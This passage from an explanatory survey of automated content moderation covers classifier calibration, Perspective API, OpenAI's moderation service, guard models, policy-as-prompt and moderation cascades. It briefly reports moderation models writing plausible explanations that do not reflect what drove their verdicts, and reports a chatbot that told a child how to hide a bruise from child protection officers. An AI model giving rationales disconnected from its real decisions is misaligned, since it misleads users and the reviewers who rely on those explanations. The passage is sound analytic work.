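A model can also pick up accidental patterns. Markov and colleagues found that their model flagged the bare phrase "all immigrants", probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. It also gave high hate scores to texts with a "#", since many of its hateful examples were short tweets. To find such patterns, the team deleted pieces of a text until its score dropped below 0.8, then looked at what was left. On average, 16 of 722 characters remained. About 97% of these remnants were unsafe. For some of the rest, the team wrote contrasting examples to add to the training data. Similar accidental patterns help explain why classifiers over-flag some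 dialects and mentions of minority groups.

### Calibration and thresholds

A classifier can rank items well even if its scores are wrong as probabilities. It is calibrated if, among the items it scores at about 0.8, about 80% have the label. Engineers check this on labelled items kept out of training. If only 60% of the items with a raw score of 0.8 are violations, they convert 0.8 to 0.6. A common method, isotonic regression, fits a conversion curve that can rise or stay level but never falls, so it never reverses the ranking of two items.

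Calibration is only valid for a pool like the one the engineers used. In a pool split evenly between violating and harmless comments, a calibrated score of 0.8 means four violations for every harmless comment. On a site where one comment in 100 is violating, harmless comments are 99 times as common relative to violations, so the same score means four violations for every 99 harmless comments, or about 4%. A model trained on texts chosen by active learning has the same problem, because violations are far more common in its training data than on the live service.

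The company then chooses a threshold for each category and each action, ideally by testing several on a random sample of its own content. Winder and colleagues found that platforms also label live items the model is unsure about after launch and use them to improve it. A retrained model may distribute its scores differently, so an old threshold can remove more or fewer posts than before. The company may also be unable to trace a bad model back to its training data, because privacy rules can require it to delete that data.

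### Perspective API

Perspective is a free service that has scored online comments for toxicity since 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Perspective also scores attributes such as insults, threats and profanity, and it covers 18 languages. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its users included the New York Times. They also found 241 research papers that used or studied it. Some used it to filter the training data of language models, and others used it to grade the models' answers.

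In Jigsaw's documentation, a score of 0.8 for the comment "You are an idiot" is a prediction that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. (The documentation is quoted in a discussion on the code pages of Unitary, which makes a rival classifier called Detoxify.) The score does not measure severity, so a crude insult that everyone recognises could score higher than a veiled death threat that half of readers miss. It also does not show whether a comment breaks a site's rules, since one forum may allow people to call a politician an idiot and another may not.

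The score is doubtful even as a prediction of how readers will react. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a test of how often language models produce toxic text, treated it as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the model with isotonic regression. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised scores against a dataset split evenly between toxic and non-toxic comments, which resembles no real forum. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared the scores with people's own ratings. The share of comments that people found toxic rose with the score, but non-toxic comments outnumbered toxic ones in every band except the highest, where the two were about equal. One compliment containing a swear word scored 0.83, although every rater found it not at all toxic. The study counted a comment as toxic only if its median rating was at least "moderately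 toxic", which may explain part of the gap. The scores were still useful for ranking comments, but a site that took 0.8 to mean that most readers would object would often have been wrong.

Hartmann and colleagues also found that the training labels did not match the public definition of a toxic comment, which is one that is both rude and likely to drive people away. Raters could apply the label if either was true. Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers. When other researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. A website's filter could therefore have become much more lenient even if its threshold stayed the same.

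Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until December 31, 2026, and then close it, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool has fallen and it has new priorities. It is not helping users migrate. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still study them, but after the shutdown nobody outside Google will be able to score a new comment with Perspective.

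*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that many platforms are turning to large language models instead. A site that switches classifiers cannot simply keep its old thresholds. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that Perspective's toxicity scores for tweets had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with the highest category score from OpenAI's moderation service. The services' scores broadly agree on which tweets are worse, but they will differ on many individual tweets.

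### OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI's service is also free. A developer sends text, an image or both, and receives a score and a yes-or-no verdict for each of 13 categories, along with an overall flag. OpenAI built the current model on GPT-4o and introduced it in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it only for violence. Chance and Chang point out that developers can see the categories but not the threshold between a yes and a no.

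Only six categories, covering violence, self-harm and adult sexual content, work on images. The other seven, which include hate and sexual content involving minors, always score 0 for an image sent without text. A developer who takes that 0 as a sign of safety could publish a picture that the model never checked for such content. A separate field shows which categories the model checked the image for. OpenAI tells developers never to send suspected child sexual abuse material to this service and offers approved organisations a different classifier for it.

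Chatbot developers can request scores for a prompt and its answer in the same call that generates the answer, but doing so does not block anything. If the application displays the answer word by word, the scores arrive only once it is complete, when the user may already have read it. A refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harm. OpenAI therefore advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

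OpenAI said in 2024 that the new scores more accurately represented the probability of a violation and would be more consistent across future models. That probability refers to OpenAI's categories, which may differ from the developer's own rules. OpenAI also warns in its guide that developers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate as it upgrades the model. Hartmann and colleagues see the same dependence that Perspective created, since the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" can change. The risk may be mostly theoretical so far, because OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated June 2, still describes the September 2024 version.

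### What vendors sell and what buyers can check

Winder and colleagues found that smaller platforms seldom train their own models and often rely on vendors. Hive, which supplies Bluesky's image classifier, sells scores and leaves the decisions to the customer. According to Hive's *Visual Moderation* documentation, its model has many heads, each of which gives a few classes scores that add up to 1. The gun head, for example, has classes for a gun in someone's hand, a gun not in hand, an animated gun and no gun. Hive suggests starting with a threshold of 0.90.

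That threshold can miss obvious cases. If a picture scores 0.50 for a gun in hand, 0.45 for an animated gun and 0.05 for "no gun", neither gun class reaches 0.90, although the two together score 0.95. Hive suggests that customers who care most about recall could instead flag any picture that scores below 0.1 for "no gun". For video, Hive checks one frame per second by default, so it can miss an image that appears only briefly between two checked frames.

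The scores also depend on how the vendor defines each class. Hive says its scores reflect the model's certainty that an image meets Hive's own definition. Its "suggestive" class includes shirtless men, so a classification that is correct by Hive's definition can be a false positive on a site that allows beach photos. The meaning of a score can also vary between one vendor's products. Sightengine's image scores reflect the model's confidence, while its text scores reflect how likely someone is to find the text problematic.

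Vendors make several kinds of claims about quality, and a buyer can test only some of them.

| Claim | What a buyer can do |
|---|---|
| The service detects a certain kind of content | Compare the published definition with the buyer's policy and submit borderline examples |
| OpenAI's AUPRC on public text ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content | Run OpenAI's published test set through the service; the figures date from September 2024 |
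| The moderation model that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 did 42% better than its predecessor on a test in 40 languages | Nothing directly, because the test is internal; the buyer can test its own languages |
| Hive used 2.6 million labelled images to teach its model one new class, "undressed" | Nothing, and the number does not measure accuracy |

The most useful test is one the buyer runs on its own content, with labels from its own reviewers. Hive also recommends choosing thresholds on a natural distribution of the customer's data. A free trial may not allow enough data for this. Hive's demonstration version accepts 100 requests a day unless the company raises the limit, and the full product requires an annual contract. If one image in 1,000 violates the buyer's policy, 100 random images a day will include about one violation every ten days. The buyer can measure recall faster by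 submitting images that its reviewers have already removed, but the result will probably be too favourable because the test leaves out violations that nobody found.

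## Language models that apply a written policy

A site that buys a trained classifier also gets the vendor's definitions, which it can't rewrite. A large language model can apply the site's own rules, because the policy goes into the model's input along with the item. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) named this approach in *Policy-as-Prompt*, a study from Spotify. The site can add a rule by editing the policy text, whereas adding one to a trained classifier can mean relabelling data and retraining.

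Writing a policy can take much less work than building a labelled dataset. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 58,928 labelled prompts to make a model that recognises harmful requests about finance, medicine and law. The dataset also covers general topics. A company using policy-as-prompt might instead write a page of rules for each field, but the rules don't supply knowledge the model lacks. One *ExpGuard* example asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, and a model without that information can't recognise that the request breaks a rule against misleading investors.

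### From a policy to a score

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study from Meta, set out the method formally. Software joins three texts into one input, q:

q = instruction + policy + content

The model then gives P(y = 1 | q), the probability that the content violates the policy, given that input. The system flags the item if

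P(y = 1 | q) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. The "content" can include context. In Meta's sample prompt it contains an account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts, and the policy takes the form of steps that the model works through before its conclusion.

The probability comes from the way a language model writes. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every possible next token it calculates a raw value called a logit. If the instruction asks for "Yes" or "No", software can read the logits of those two tokens and ignore the rest. *RePolicy* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents, scored Google's ShieldGemma model in this way. If a is the logit for "Yes" and b the logit for "No", then

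p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose a policy forbids insulting other users, and someone writes "You idiot, I love you" to a friend. In this invented example, the model gives "Yes" a logit of 2.0 and "No" a logit of 0.5, so p = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82. With a threshold of 0.7, the system flags the post. The platform then adds a sentence to the policy that allows affectionate teasing, without changing the model's weights. The logits for the same post become 0.4 and 1.6, p falls to 1.49 / (1.49 + 4.95) = 0.23, and the post stays up.

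The formula is equivalent to 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᵃ⁻ᵇ⁾). This is the logistic formula of a trained classifier, with the difference between two logits replacing the weighted sum of words. The same caution about calibration applies.

### Wording and meaning

Because the policy is part of the model's input, its wording directly affects decisions. Palla and colleagues tested this on 2,115 playlist requests written by users of a large music platform and labelled by moderators. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the requests into categories under several versions of one policy. It was most accurate with the version that used sections and bullet points, and least accurate with the wordiest. It was almost equally accurate with a concise version (78.97%) and one with altered punctuation (78.90%), but it classified some requests differently under the two. A platform that compared only overall accuracy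 could switch between them without noticing that it had changed whose requests it blocked.

When Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to the policy, accuracy rose on average, although some categories gained more than others. Wording the same rules more elaborately lowered accuracy, so length itself wasn't the problem.

A reviewer should change its verdict when a rule changes, but not when only the wording does. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested for both behaviors in four small commercial models that judged records of AI agents' actions. They replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", reordered clauses, or moved the exceptions to the front, and three annotators confirmed that each rewrite meant the same as the original. These rewrites reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the changes that occurred when the same prompt ran twice. Moving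 the exceptions had the largest effect in three of the four models, which is a concern for content policies because they tend to have many exceptions.

Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one reversed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all of them from unsafe to safe. The smallest effect of a real policy change was more than three times the largest effect of a rewording, although Weng and colleagues describe the models' reactions to the two as comparable in strength. Rewording caused no excess reversals in a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, so some of the sensitivity to wording may come from using cheap models, which high-volume review usually requires.

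### Guard models

Chatbot companies often use guard models, which are language models tuned to classify prompts and answers. Many have a built-in list of harms. Meta's Llama Guard is the best-known family, and WildGuard is a rival from academic researchers. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) notes that WildGuard's input template contains no policy text and reports that it did significantly worse on tests with custom policies.

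Other guard models take the policy at run time. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. A developer supplies a written policy, and the model reasons about it and returns a label with an explanation. *CourtGuard* (2026) followed OpenAI's instructions for the model and put the policy in a developer message and the text to be judged in a user message. Models generally give developers' instructions priority over users', so a post that tells the model to ignore the policy should be less likely to succeed.

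ShieldGemma is harder to classify. *RePolicy* could insert its own written guideline into the model's template, but *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists ShieldGemma as a fixed-list model because its developers trained it on only four policies. How a model handles an unfamiliar list is more informative than its category. Li and colleagues gave models a list of harms and asked whether a text was unsafe and, if so, which item it violated. The table shows overall results on four datasets.

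| Model | Correct on safe or unsafe | Correct on the category |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 80% | 63% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 82% | 70% |
| Qwen3 (8B), a general-purpose model | 84% | 72% |
| GSPR, trained from Qwen3 | 86% | 78% |

When Li and colleagues read Llama Guard's output, they found that it answered in its own fixed format whatever list they supplied, so its 2% result doesn't mean that it can't tell fraud from violence. This may not matter to a developer who needs only a general safety filter, but one who has written special rules for a school or a bank would get verdicts under someone else's policy. The result for Qwen3 suggests that a model doesn't need special safety tuning to use a supplied list. GSPR did better still after training on 19 different lists, which left it less able to rely on memorising one.

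### Changing one rule

The direct way to test whether a model uses its policy is to keep the item the same and change a rule that should reverse the verdict. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) collects images for this purpose. In one pair, a picture of a regulated product is acceptable under a policy that allows educational presentation and forbidden under one that doesn't. A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it is right exactly once in each such pair.

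Ordinary accuracy tests can fail to reveal that a detector ignores the rules it is given. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, examined seven public tests of whether text complies with written rules. On four of them, a simple model that counted words and never saw the rules scored so well that the test could not show whether a detector had used the rules. In one example, a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company has kept it for 400. A guard model correctly flags the violation, but it still flags the case when the rule is removed or replaced with an unrelated one.

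This is unsurprising for Llama Guard 3, which never receives the rule. Latent Policy Guard is a more troubling case because it does receive the rule. It identified the position of the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when Sadhu and colleagues replaced the clause with one that permitted the conduct. This problem, which they call "rule blindness", affected every fast detector they tested but not the models that reasoned step by step before answering. That difference may partly explain why the general-purpose models tested by Weng and colleagues did respond to a change of policy, although those tests changed the strictness of a whole policy rather than a single clause.

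A model can apply a policy change in one output and miss it in another. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a system with two outputs, one for whether an action is safe and one for whether it complies with the policy. One request was to keep some data for 90 days, which the policy allowed. After an edit cut the limit to 30 days, the first output correctly changed from safe to unsafe, but the second still marked the request as compliant. A company that logged only the second output would have no sign that the system had failed to apply the new limit.

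Developers can train a model to follow the policy it is given instead of memorised rules. *SingGuard* (2026) trained a model on full policies, partial policies, single rules and rewritten rules. It also narrowed rules, widened them or added exemptions, then relabelled the examples under the edited policy. A model that has memorised "pictures of knives are unsafe" does badly on such examples, because the right answer depends on which rule is in force. This training helps but doesn't solve the problem. *AdaGuard* (2026), another guard model for custom policies, identified the complete set of broken rules in 77% of its main test examples. In the rest, it missed a rule or named a wrong one.

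### Meta's experiments with reinforcement learning

Prompting alone may not make a model accurate enough, so Liu and colleagues at Meta also trained models to apply policies. They used three tasks from Meta's production data but identified them only as Task 1, Task 2 and Task 3, so outsiders can't tell which violations the results cover. The models were small versions of Qwen, an open-weight model family from Alibaba.

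Expert labels are scarce even at Meta. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend about two months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Each round of corrections adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises labelling costs at least tenfold.

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model the correct output for each example and adjusts the weights to make that output more likely. Reinforcement learning lets the model write several answers, gives each a reward R, and makes the better answers more likely. The method that Liu and colleagues used compares each reward with those of the other answers to the same example:

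A = (R − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers have the correct label, those two earn 1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training then favours whatever the model wrote in the two correct answers.

Models trained in this way on a few hundred examples (661 for Task 1 and 200 for Task 3) often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands. Reinforcement learning also helped models already fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, raising their recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 percentage points. This metric is the share of violations a model catches when its threshold is set so that 90% of its flags are correct. The gain was small for models already fine-tuned on tens of thousands of examples.

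The study's highest estimate, a hundredfold saving in labels, is based on narrower evidence. If all eight answers earn the same reward, A is zero for each and the model learns nothing from the example. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for examples on which a model's trial answers disagreed. Training on 61 of these did as well on Task 1 as training on all 677 examples. They tried this on only one task. The exact counts are also uncertain, because the reported sizes of the three groups of examples add up to 703, not 677.

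Using fewer labels also required more computing. On Task 1, recall at 90% precision was 0.17 when the model generated eight answers per example and 0.65 when it generated 64. This trade suits a company with plenty of processors and few policy experts, but a small platform may find labels easier to get than processors.

#### Shrinking explanations

When the reward depended on the final label, the models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some were an almost empty sentence followed by "True" or "False". The reward was no higher for answers with a careful argument, so nothing in the training preserved the argument. The measured rate of factual errors also fell, but only because shorter explanations contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

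Liu and colleagues then added rewards for using the required format, for explanations of a suitable length, and for reasoning that met written criteria. Judgments on those criteria came from either another model or human annotations. The table gives the Task 1 results as F1, which combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1 and is low if either is low.

| What earned a reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
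|---|---|---|
| Correct label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| The same, plus length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| The same, plus quality of reasoning | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Asking for longer explanations did not help one of the two models, but checking the quality of the explanations helped both. Even with that check, precision was only 0.54, so nearly half of the flagged items in this test were harmless. Elsewhere the study reports an F1 of 0.87 for the same task and the same Qwen3 model, so readers shouldn't compare scores across its experiments.

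#### Scores at the extremes

Reasoning before answering also made the scores less useful. By the time the model reaches the label, its reasoning usually contains the conclusion, so the probability of "True" is close to 0 or 1. Wrong verdicts look as certain as right ones, and moving the threshold hardly changes which items the system flags.

One fix is to run the model several times and average the results. If four runs on the same post give 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.97, the average is 0.74, which reflects the one run whose reasoning led to the opposite conclusion. On Task 2, averaging raised recall at 90% precision by 3 to 5 percentage points, but the platform has to pay for every run, and using more than four added little benefit.

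Another fix worked better and needs only one run. The model gives a first decision, answers specific questions, such as whether the content contains a web address, and then gives a final decision. On Task 3, this raised recall at 90% precision (the share of violations caught when 90% of flags are correct) from 5% to 59%.

### When the explanation isn't the reason

A platform can use a model's written reasoning to explain to a user why it removed a post, which it can't do with a score alone. But the explanation may not describe what produced the decision. If the model writes the decision before the explanation, the explanation can't have influenced it. Putting the reasoning first doesn't solve the problem, because training that rewards the final label also rewards any text that leads to that label.

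Liu and colleagues observed this in their own models. When they fine-tuned a model before reinforcement learning, its explanations stayed orderly and followed the required steps, but factual errors became more common. The model produced plausible arguments for the expected label, but the policy in the prompt did not support them. The rule-blind detector is a similar case, since it cited the right clause but the clause's content had little to do with its verdict.

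A platform can test a model's explanation by changing something the explanation cites. If a user is told that a post broke the rule on threats, engineers can delete that rule from the policy and run the post through the model again. If the model still flags the post, and no other rule covers it, the rule on threats did not determine the result. Few users could run this test. Appeal reviewers should therefore compare the post with the policy afresh, because a persuasive explanation is weak evidence that the decision was right.

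### Deciding by precedent

Some systems compare a post with earlier cases instead of interpreting a rule. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CaseLaw, from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. A model named NoteCap first converts a post's text, images, video and sound into a structured summary that keeps suspicious phrases word for word. A second model turns the summary into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of labelled posts. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts only if the new post meets it. The post gets the most common label among the cases that count, or goes to a person if none do.

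Staff change the policy by changing the labels in the library. Lu and colleagues tested this on posts that stir up hostility between men and women. Their revised policy added exemptions, including one for factual statements about a particular person. In the invented example below, a user complains that her ex-husband never did any housework, and the software retrieves four cases.

| Retrieved case | Similarity | Threshold | Old label | New label |
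|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ex-boyfriend's unpaid debts | 0.91 | 0.85 | Medium risk | Safe |
| One husband's drinking | 0.88 | 0.84 | Medium risk | Safe |
| "All husbands are lazy" | 0.87 | 0.82 | Medium risk | Medium risk |
| "All men are parasites" | 0.80 | 0.90 | High risk | High risk |

The last case is too distant to be counted in the vote. The post is medium risk by three votes to none under the old labels and safe by two to one under the new ones. The votes also accurately show how the system reached its decision, which a generated explanation may not do. They don't show that the retrieved cases were the right ones to compare.

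The test collection contained 50,000 posts, and the revised policy changed the labels of 10,000. CaseLaw's average precision over four levels of risk fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its average recall fell from 83.9% to 82.8%. A fine-tuned model fell from about 77% on both measures to about 65%. A model that received the policy in its prompt and no examples averaged about 50% before the change and 46% after it. Plain policy-as-prompt therefore performed poorly on this subject, which is full of sarcasm and implication.

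The comparison is biased towards CaseLaw, however. Its library had the new labels after the policy changed, while a rival that also consulted past cases had to keep the old ones, so some of the gap is due to up-to-date labels. Updating those labels is also the main work the method requires, since people have to find and reconsider every case that an exemption affects. With a library of 1,000 cases instead of 40,000, the average F1 fell from 83.8% to 64.0%, so the method suits a large platform with a long record of decisions better than a new one.

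### Policies drafted by models

With policy-as-prompt, somebody still has to write the policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Deep Policy Research, a system that uses a model to write it. The system starts from a short definition, such as one sentence on what counts as harassment. It writes search queries, extracts possible rules from the web pages it finds, and removes or merges weak and repeated ones. Then it groups the rules into sections, looks for gaps and searches again, for three rounds in all.

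They judged each draft by how well another model reviewed content with it. On OpenAI's public test set, replacing the short definition with the drafted policy raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 for one small model and from 0.810 to 0.831 for another. When given six random labelled examples instead, both models performed worse than with the definition alone, so a few random cases are evidently no substitute for CaseLaw's 40,000.

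Wu and colleagues ran a harder test on adverts from the advertising company Taboola, for which experts had already written a policy. They replaced one section of the policy at a time and measured F1.

| Section in the prompt | Misrepresentation | Finance claims | Exploitative | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.793 | 0.714 |
| One-sentence definition | 0.701 | 0.553 | 0.839 | 0.679 |
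| Drafted by the model | 0.727 | 0.597 | 0.908 | 0.786 |
| Written by experts | 0.740 | 0.833 | 0.920 | 0.893 |

The draft nearly equalled the experts' section on misrepresentation and exploitative images but was far behind on finance. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap in finance to company-specific requirements about compliance language and disclaimers, which don't appear on the open web. Individual rules show the same problem. For example, one expert rule forbids images of famous people who died in the last six months, a limit that the company chose itself and a search engine can't find. The closest drafted rule is only a general statement that adverts may exploit dead celebrities for money.

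Some of the drafted rules were bad. One, based on a page about idioms such as "bite the bullet", warned that innocent-looking phrases can desensitise people to violence, and a model that applied it might flag ordinary conversation. Another rule was about self-harm, but it was based on a report about concealing abuse, in which a chatbot had told a child how to hide a bruise from child protection officers. Average scores improved despite these rules, so a company that looked only at the scores could adopt the rules without reading them.

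### What a prompt can't settle

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) object to relying on policy-as-prompt at all. Their technical objection is that a prompt, even one worded as a firm rule, influences a model without binding it. The platform's policy is also only one of several sets of instructions the model receives. The model developer's instructions take priority over the policy and may conflict with it, and users can plant their own instructions in the content under review.

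Human moderators help govern a community by discussing difficult cases, hearing appeals and noticing when a word's meaning has changed. Neumann and colleagues expect volunteers who stop applying the rules to lose the knowledge that helped them write good ones. They also expect communities to reword their rules to suit the model. Palla and colleagues share that worry and fear that platforms will prefer simple, uniform policies because models handle them well. Neumann and colleagues conclude that a model should only assist or supplement human judgment because it can't take responsibility for a decision. They give reasons for these predictions but no experimental evidence.

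Supporters can reply that a written policy is easier to inspect and correct than a classifier's weights. Jigsaw changed Perspective without version numbers, and its users had no policy text to compare. With policy-as-prompt, a platform can keep every version of the policy, and Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy" that records each change and the reason for it. A reviewer could then test a disputed post against the old and new wording. If a rule flags posts by survivors describing their own abuse, staff can add an exception the same day.

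Neumann and colleagues accept that editing a sentence is quicker than retraining, but point out that drafting and testing the new wording also take time. Inspecting prompts has limits too. Some moderators want to keep their prompts secret so that users can't work around them, and even a published prompt doesn't show which of its rules the model followed.

Language models aren't guaranteed to follow a written policy, but neither are trained classifiers or human reviewers, so this objection is weaker than it sounds. It is still a good reason to test a prompt by changing its rules, and to test it again whenever the wording or the model changes. The objection about deliberation would hold even for a model that never misread a policy, because people would still disagree about whether to allow affectionate insults, and someone would have to hear them out before editing the rule.

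## How cheap filters, large models and people share the work

Having the best available language model judge every upload against a platform's policy would be very expensive. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UNIVID*, compared the cost of having a model describe a million videos for review. The cost was $4,830 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, $3,444 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and $180 with a smaller model that they built at ByteDance, the company that created TikTok. High-traffic platforms receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day, according to Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*. At 200 million videos a day, Gemini would cost about $250 million a year and the smaller model about $13 million.

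If a platform ran a large model on every video, most of the money would go on harmless ones. Large platforms therefore often use a cascade, in which a cheap filter checks everything and passes only suspicious items to a costlier model or a person. *GMP* (2026), a test of moderation under changing rules, found that mid-sized models could handle most routine content at a much lower cost than the strongest ones.

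### Cost and recall

In a cascade with one filter and one large model, the average cost per item is

C = c₁ + s × c₂

Running a filter before a large model costs c₁ + s × c₂ per item, where c₁ is the filter's cost per item, s is the share of items it passes on, and c₂ is the large model's cost per item. Suppose a filter costs $20 per million videos and passes 2.5% of them to a model that costs $3,444 per million. Together they cost $20 + 0.025 × $3,444 ≈ $106 per million videos, about 3% of the cost of running the large model on everything.

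The saving comes at the expense of recall, because the large model never sees what the filter discards. Overall recall is

R = r₁ × r₂

where r₁ is the share of violations that the filter passes on and r₂ is the share of those that the large model catches. If the rates are 90% and 80%, then of 1,000 violating videos the filter passes on 900 and the model catches 720, so the cascade's recall is 72%. A flawless large model would raise it to 90% and no further. Engineers therefore set the filter's threshold low. The next stage can clear a harmless video that the filter passes on, but a violating video that the filter discards stays up unless someone reports it or another check finds it.

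A weak filter can make a cascade miss most of what its strong model would catch. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this for attacks on websites, which can be screened with the same arrangement. A strong model working alone flagged 99% of one kind of attack. When a simple filter not trained on such attacks chose which 20% of traffic to pass on, the cascade flagged only 19% of them. Using a small language model as the filter raised this to 79%. A filter that looked for unusual requests, and was not trained on any attacks, raised it to 97%. But that filter gave most attempts to bypass a login the same score as ordinary traffic, and its cascade flagged only 29% of them.

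### TikTok's two-stage system

TikTok's 2025 cascade starts with a similarity search, which Wang and colleagues call the router. A neural network turns each new video into a list of numbers, and the software compares the list with those of "seed" videos, a bank of known risky examples. The score is the similarity to the closest seed:

score = max [cos(v, s₁), cos(v, s₂), … , cos(v, sₙ)]

Here v is the new video's list, s₁ to sₙ are the seeds' lists, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and lower when their directions differ. Unlike hash matching, this comparison can find a video of the same dangerous stunt filmed by someone else.

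*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok built such a search. TikTok trained the network on 430 million videos, 230 million of them with detailed labels, so that videos with the same kind of risk would get similar lists of numbers and harmless lookalikes would not. Moderators add seeds when they notice a new trend. Software also picks seeds from dense clusters of similar videos and favours seeds whose past matches were mostly correct. Adding a seed requires no retraining, so staff could respond to a trend within a day, whereas updating a classifier took five days on average. On three new trends, the search found at least 95% of the relevant videos, while the existing classifier found less than 3%.

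Videos that pass the router go to the ranker, a multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) with about seven billion parameters in its language component. The ranker answers yes or no to a question about the video, and software converts the logits of the two answers into a score, as in policy-as-prompt. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the ranker on 300,000 examples. A third were moderation decisions, and the rest were for training it to describe videos and answer questions about images. It worked best when the prompt had separate questions about a specific problem and about whether the platform should act.

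They tested the ranker on 50,000 videos that the router had forwarded and annotators had labelled. The table gives each model's F1 at its best threshold and its area under the precision-recall curve, both out of 100.

| Model | Best F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional video classifier | 36.81 | 30.79 |
| Multimodal model before fine-tuning | 31.32 | 23.17 |
| Multimodal model after fine-tuning | 61.29 | 68.73 |

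F1 rose from 36.81 to 61.29, a relative gain of 66.5%. The large model performed worse than the old classifier until it was trained on TikTok's own labels, but this training took only 2% as many labels as the classifier's. Part of the gain may come from a closer match between training and test data, since the ranker's moderation examples had the same mix of content as the router's output.

TikTok then ran the cascade on live traffic for 12 kinds of violation. Automated actions rose by 41% on average, and by between 22% and 66% for individual violations. Wang and colleagues also report that precision improved by 19.16%, but they don't say whether this is a relative increase or percentage points. If precision had started at 60%, it would have risen to about 71% in the first case and about 79% in the second.

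The reported savings are also hard to reconcile. The router filtered out 97.5% of traffic, and the cascade reportedly cost 1.5% as much as running the ranker on everything. By the cost formula, sending the remaining 2.5% to the ranker should cost at least 2.5% as much, even with a free router. The two figures may come from different traffic or different ways of counting cost. Either way, the cascade was far cheaper than running the ranker on everything.

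A larger gap in the evidence is the router's recall. The 50,000 test videos all came from the router's output, so the test can't show which violations the router missed. The rise in automated actions doesn't show this either, because it counts only what the system caught. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router may miss violations but don't say how often.

A platform can estimate how many violations the router misses by having people label a random sample of the videos it discards. Suppose the router discards 975,000 of a million videos, and one in 1,000 of the sampled videos is violating. The router has missed about 975 violating videos. If 5,000 of the 25,000 videos it passed on are violating, its recall is 5,000 out of 5,975, or about 84%.

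### A language model as the filter

ByteDance's newer system uses its small model, UNIVID, in the filter. UNIVID writes a description of every video, and the filter combines the description with the title, any on-screen text and other signals. In a simulation at 65% precision, adding UNIVID raised the filter's recall from 72.3% to 78.2%. Later stages that receive only the filter's output therefore can't raise overall recall above 78.2%.

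A smaller version of UNIVID then approves each suspicious video or names the policy it violates. Another version also receives the three most similar cases from a library of about 100,000 past violations. Adding this version increased detection of previously missed violations from 51.1% to 53.6% but lowered precision from 85.4% to 78.3%. Yang and colleagues estimate, again by simulation, that the full system cut missed violations from 0.255% to 0.146% of views. It also replaced more than 1,000 models that each enforced a single policy.

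### One review for many adverts

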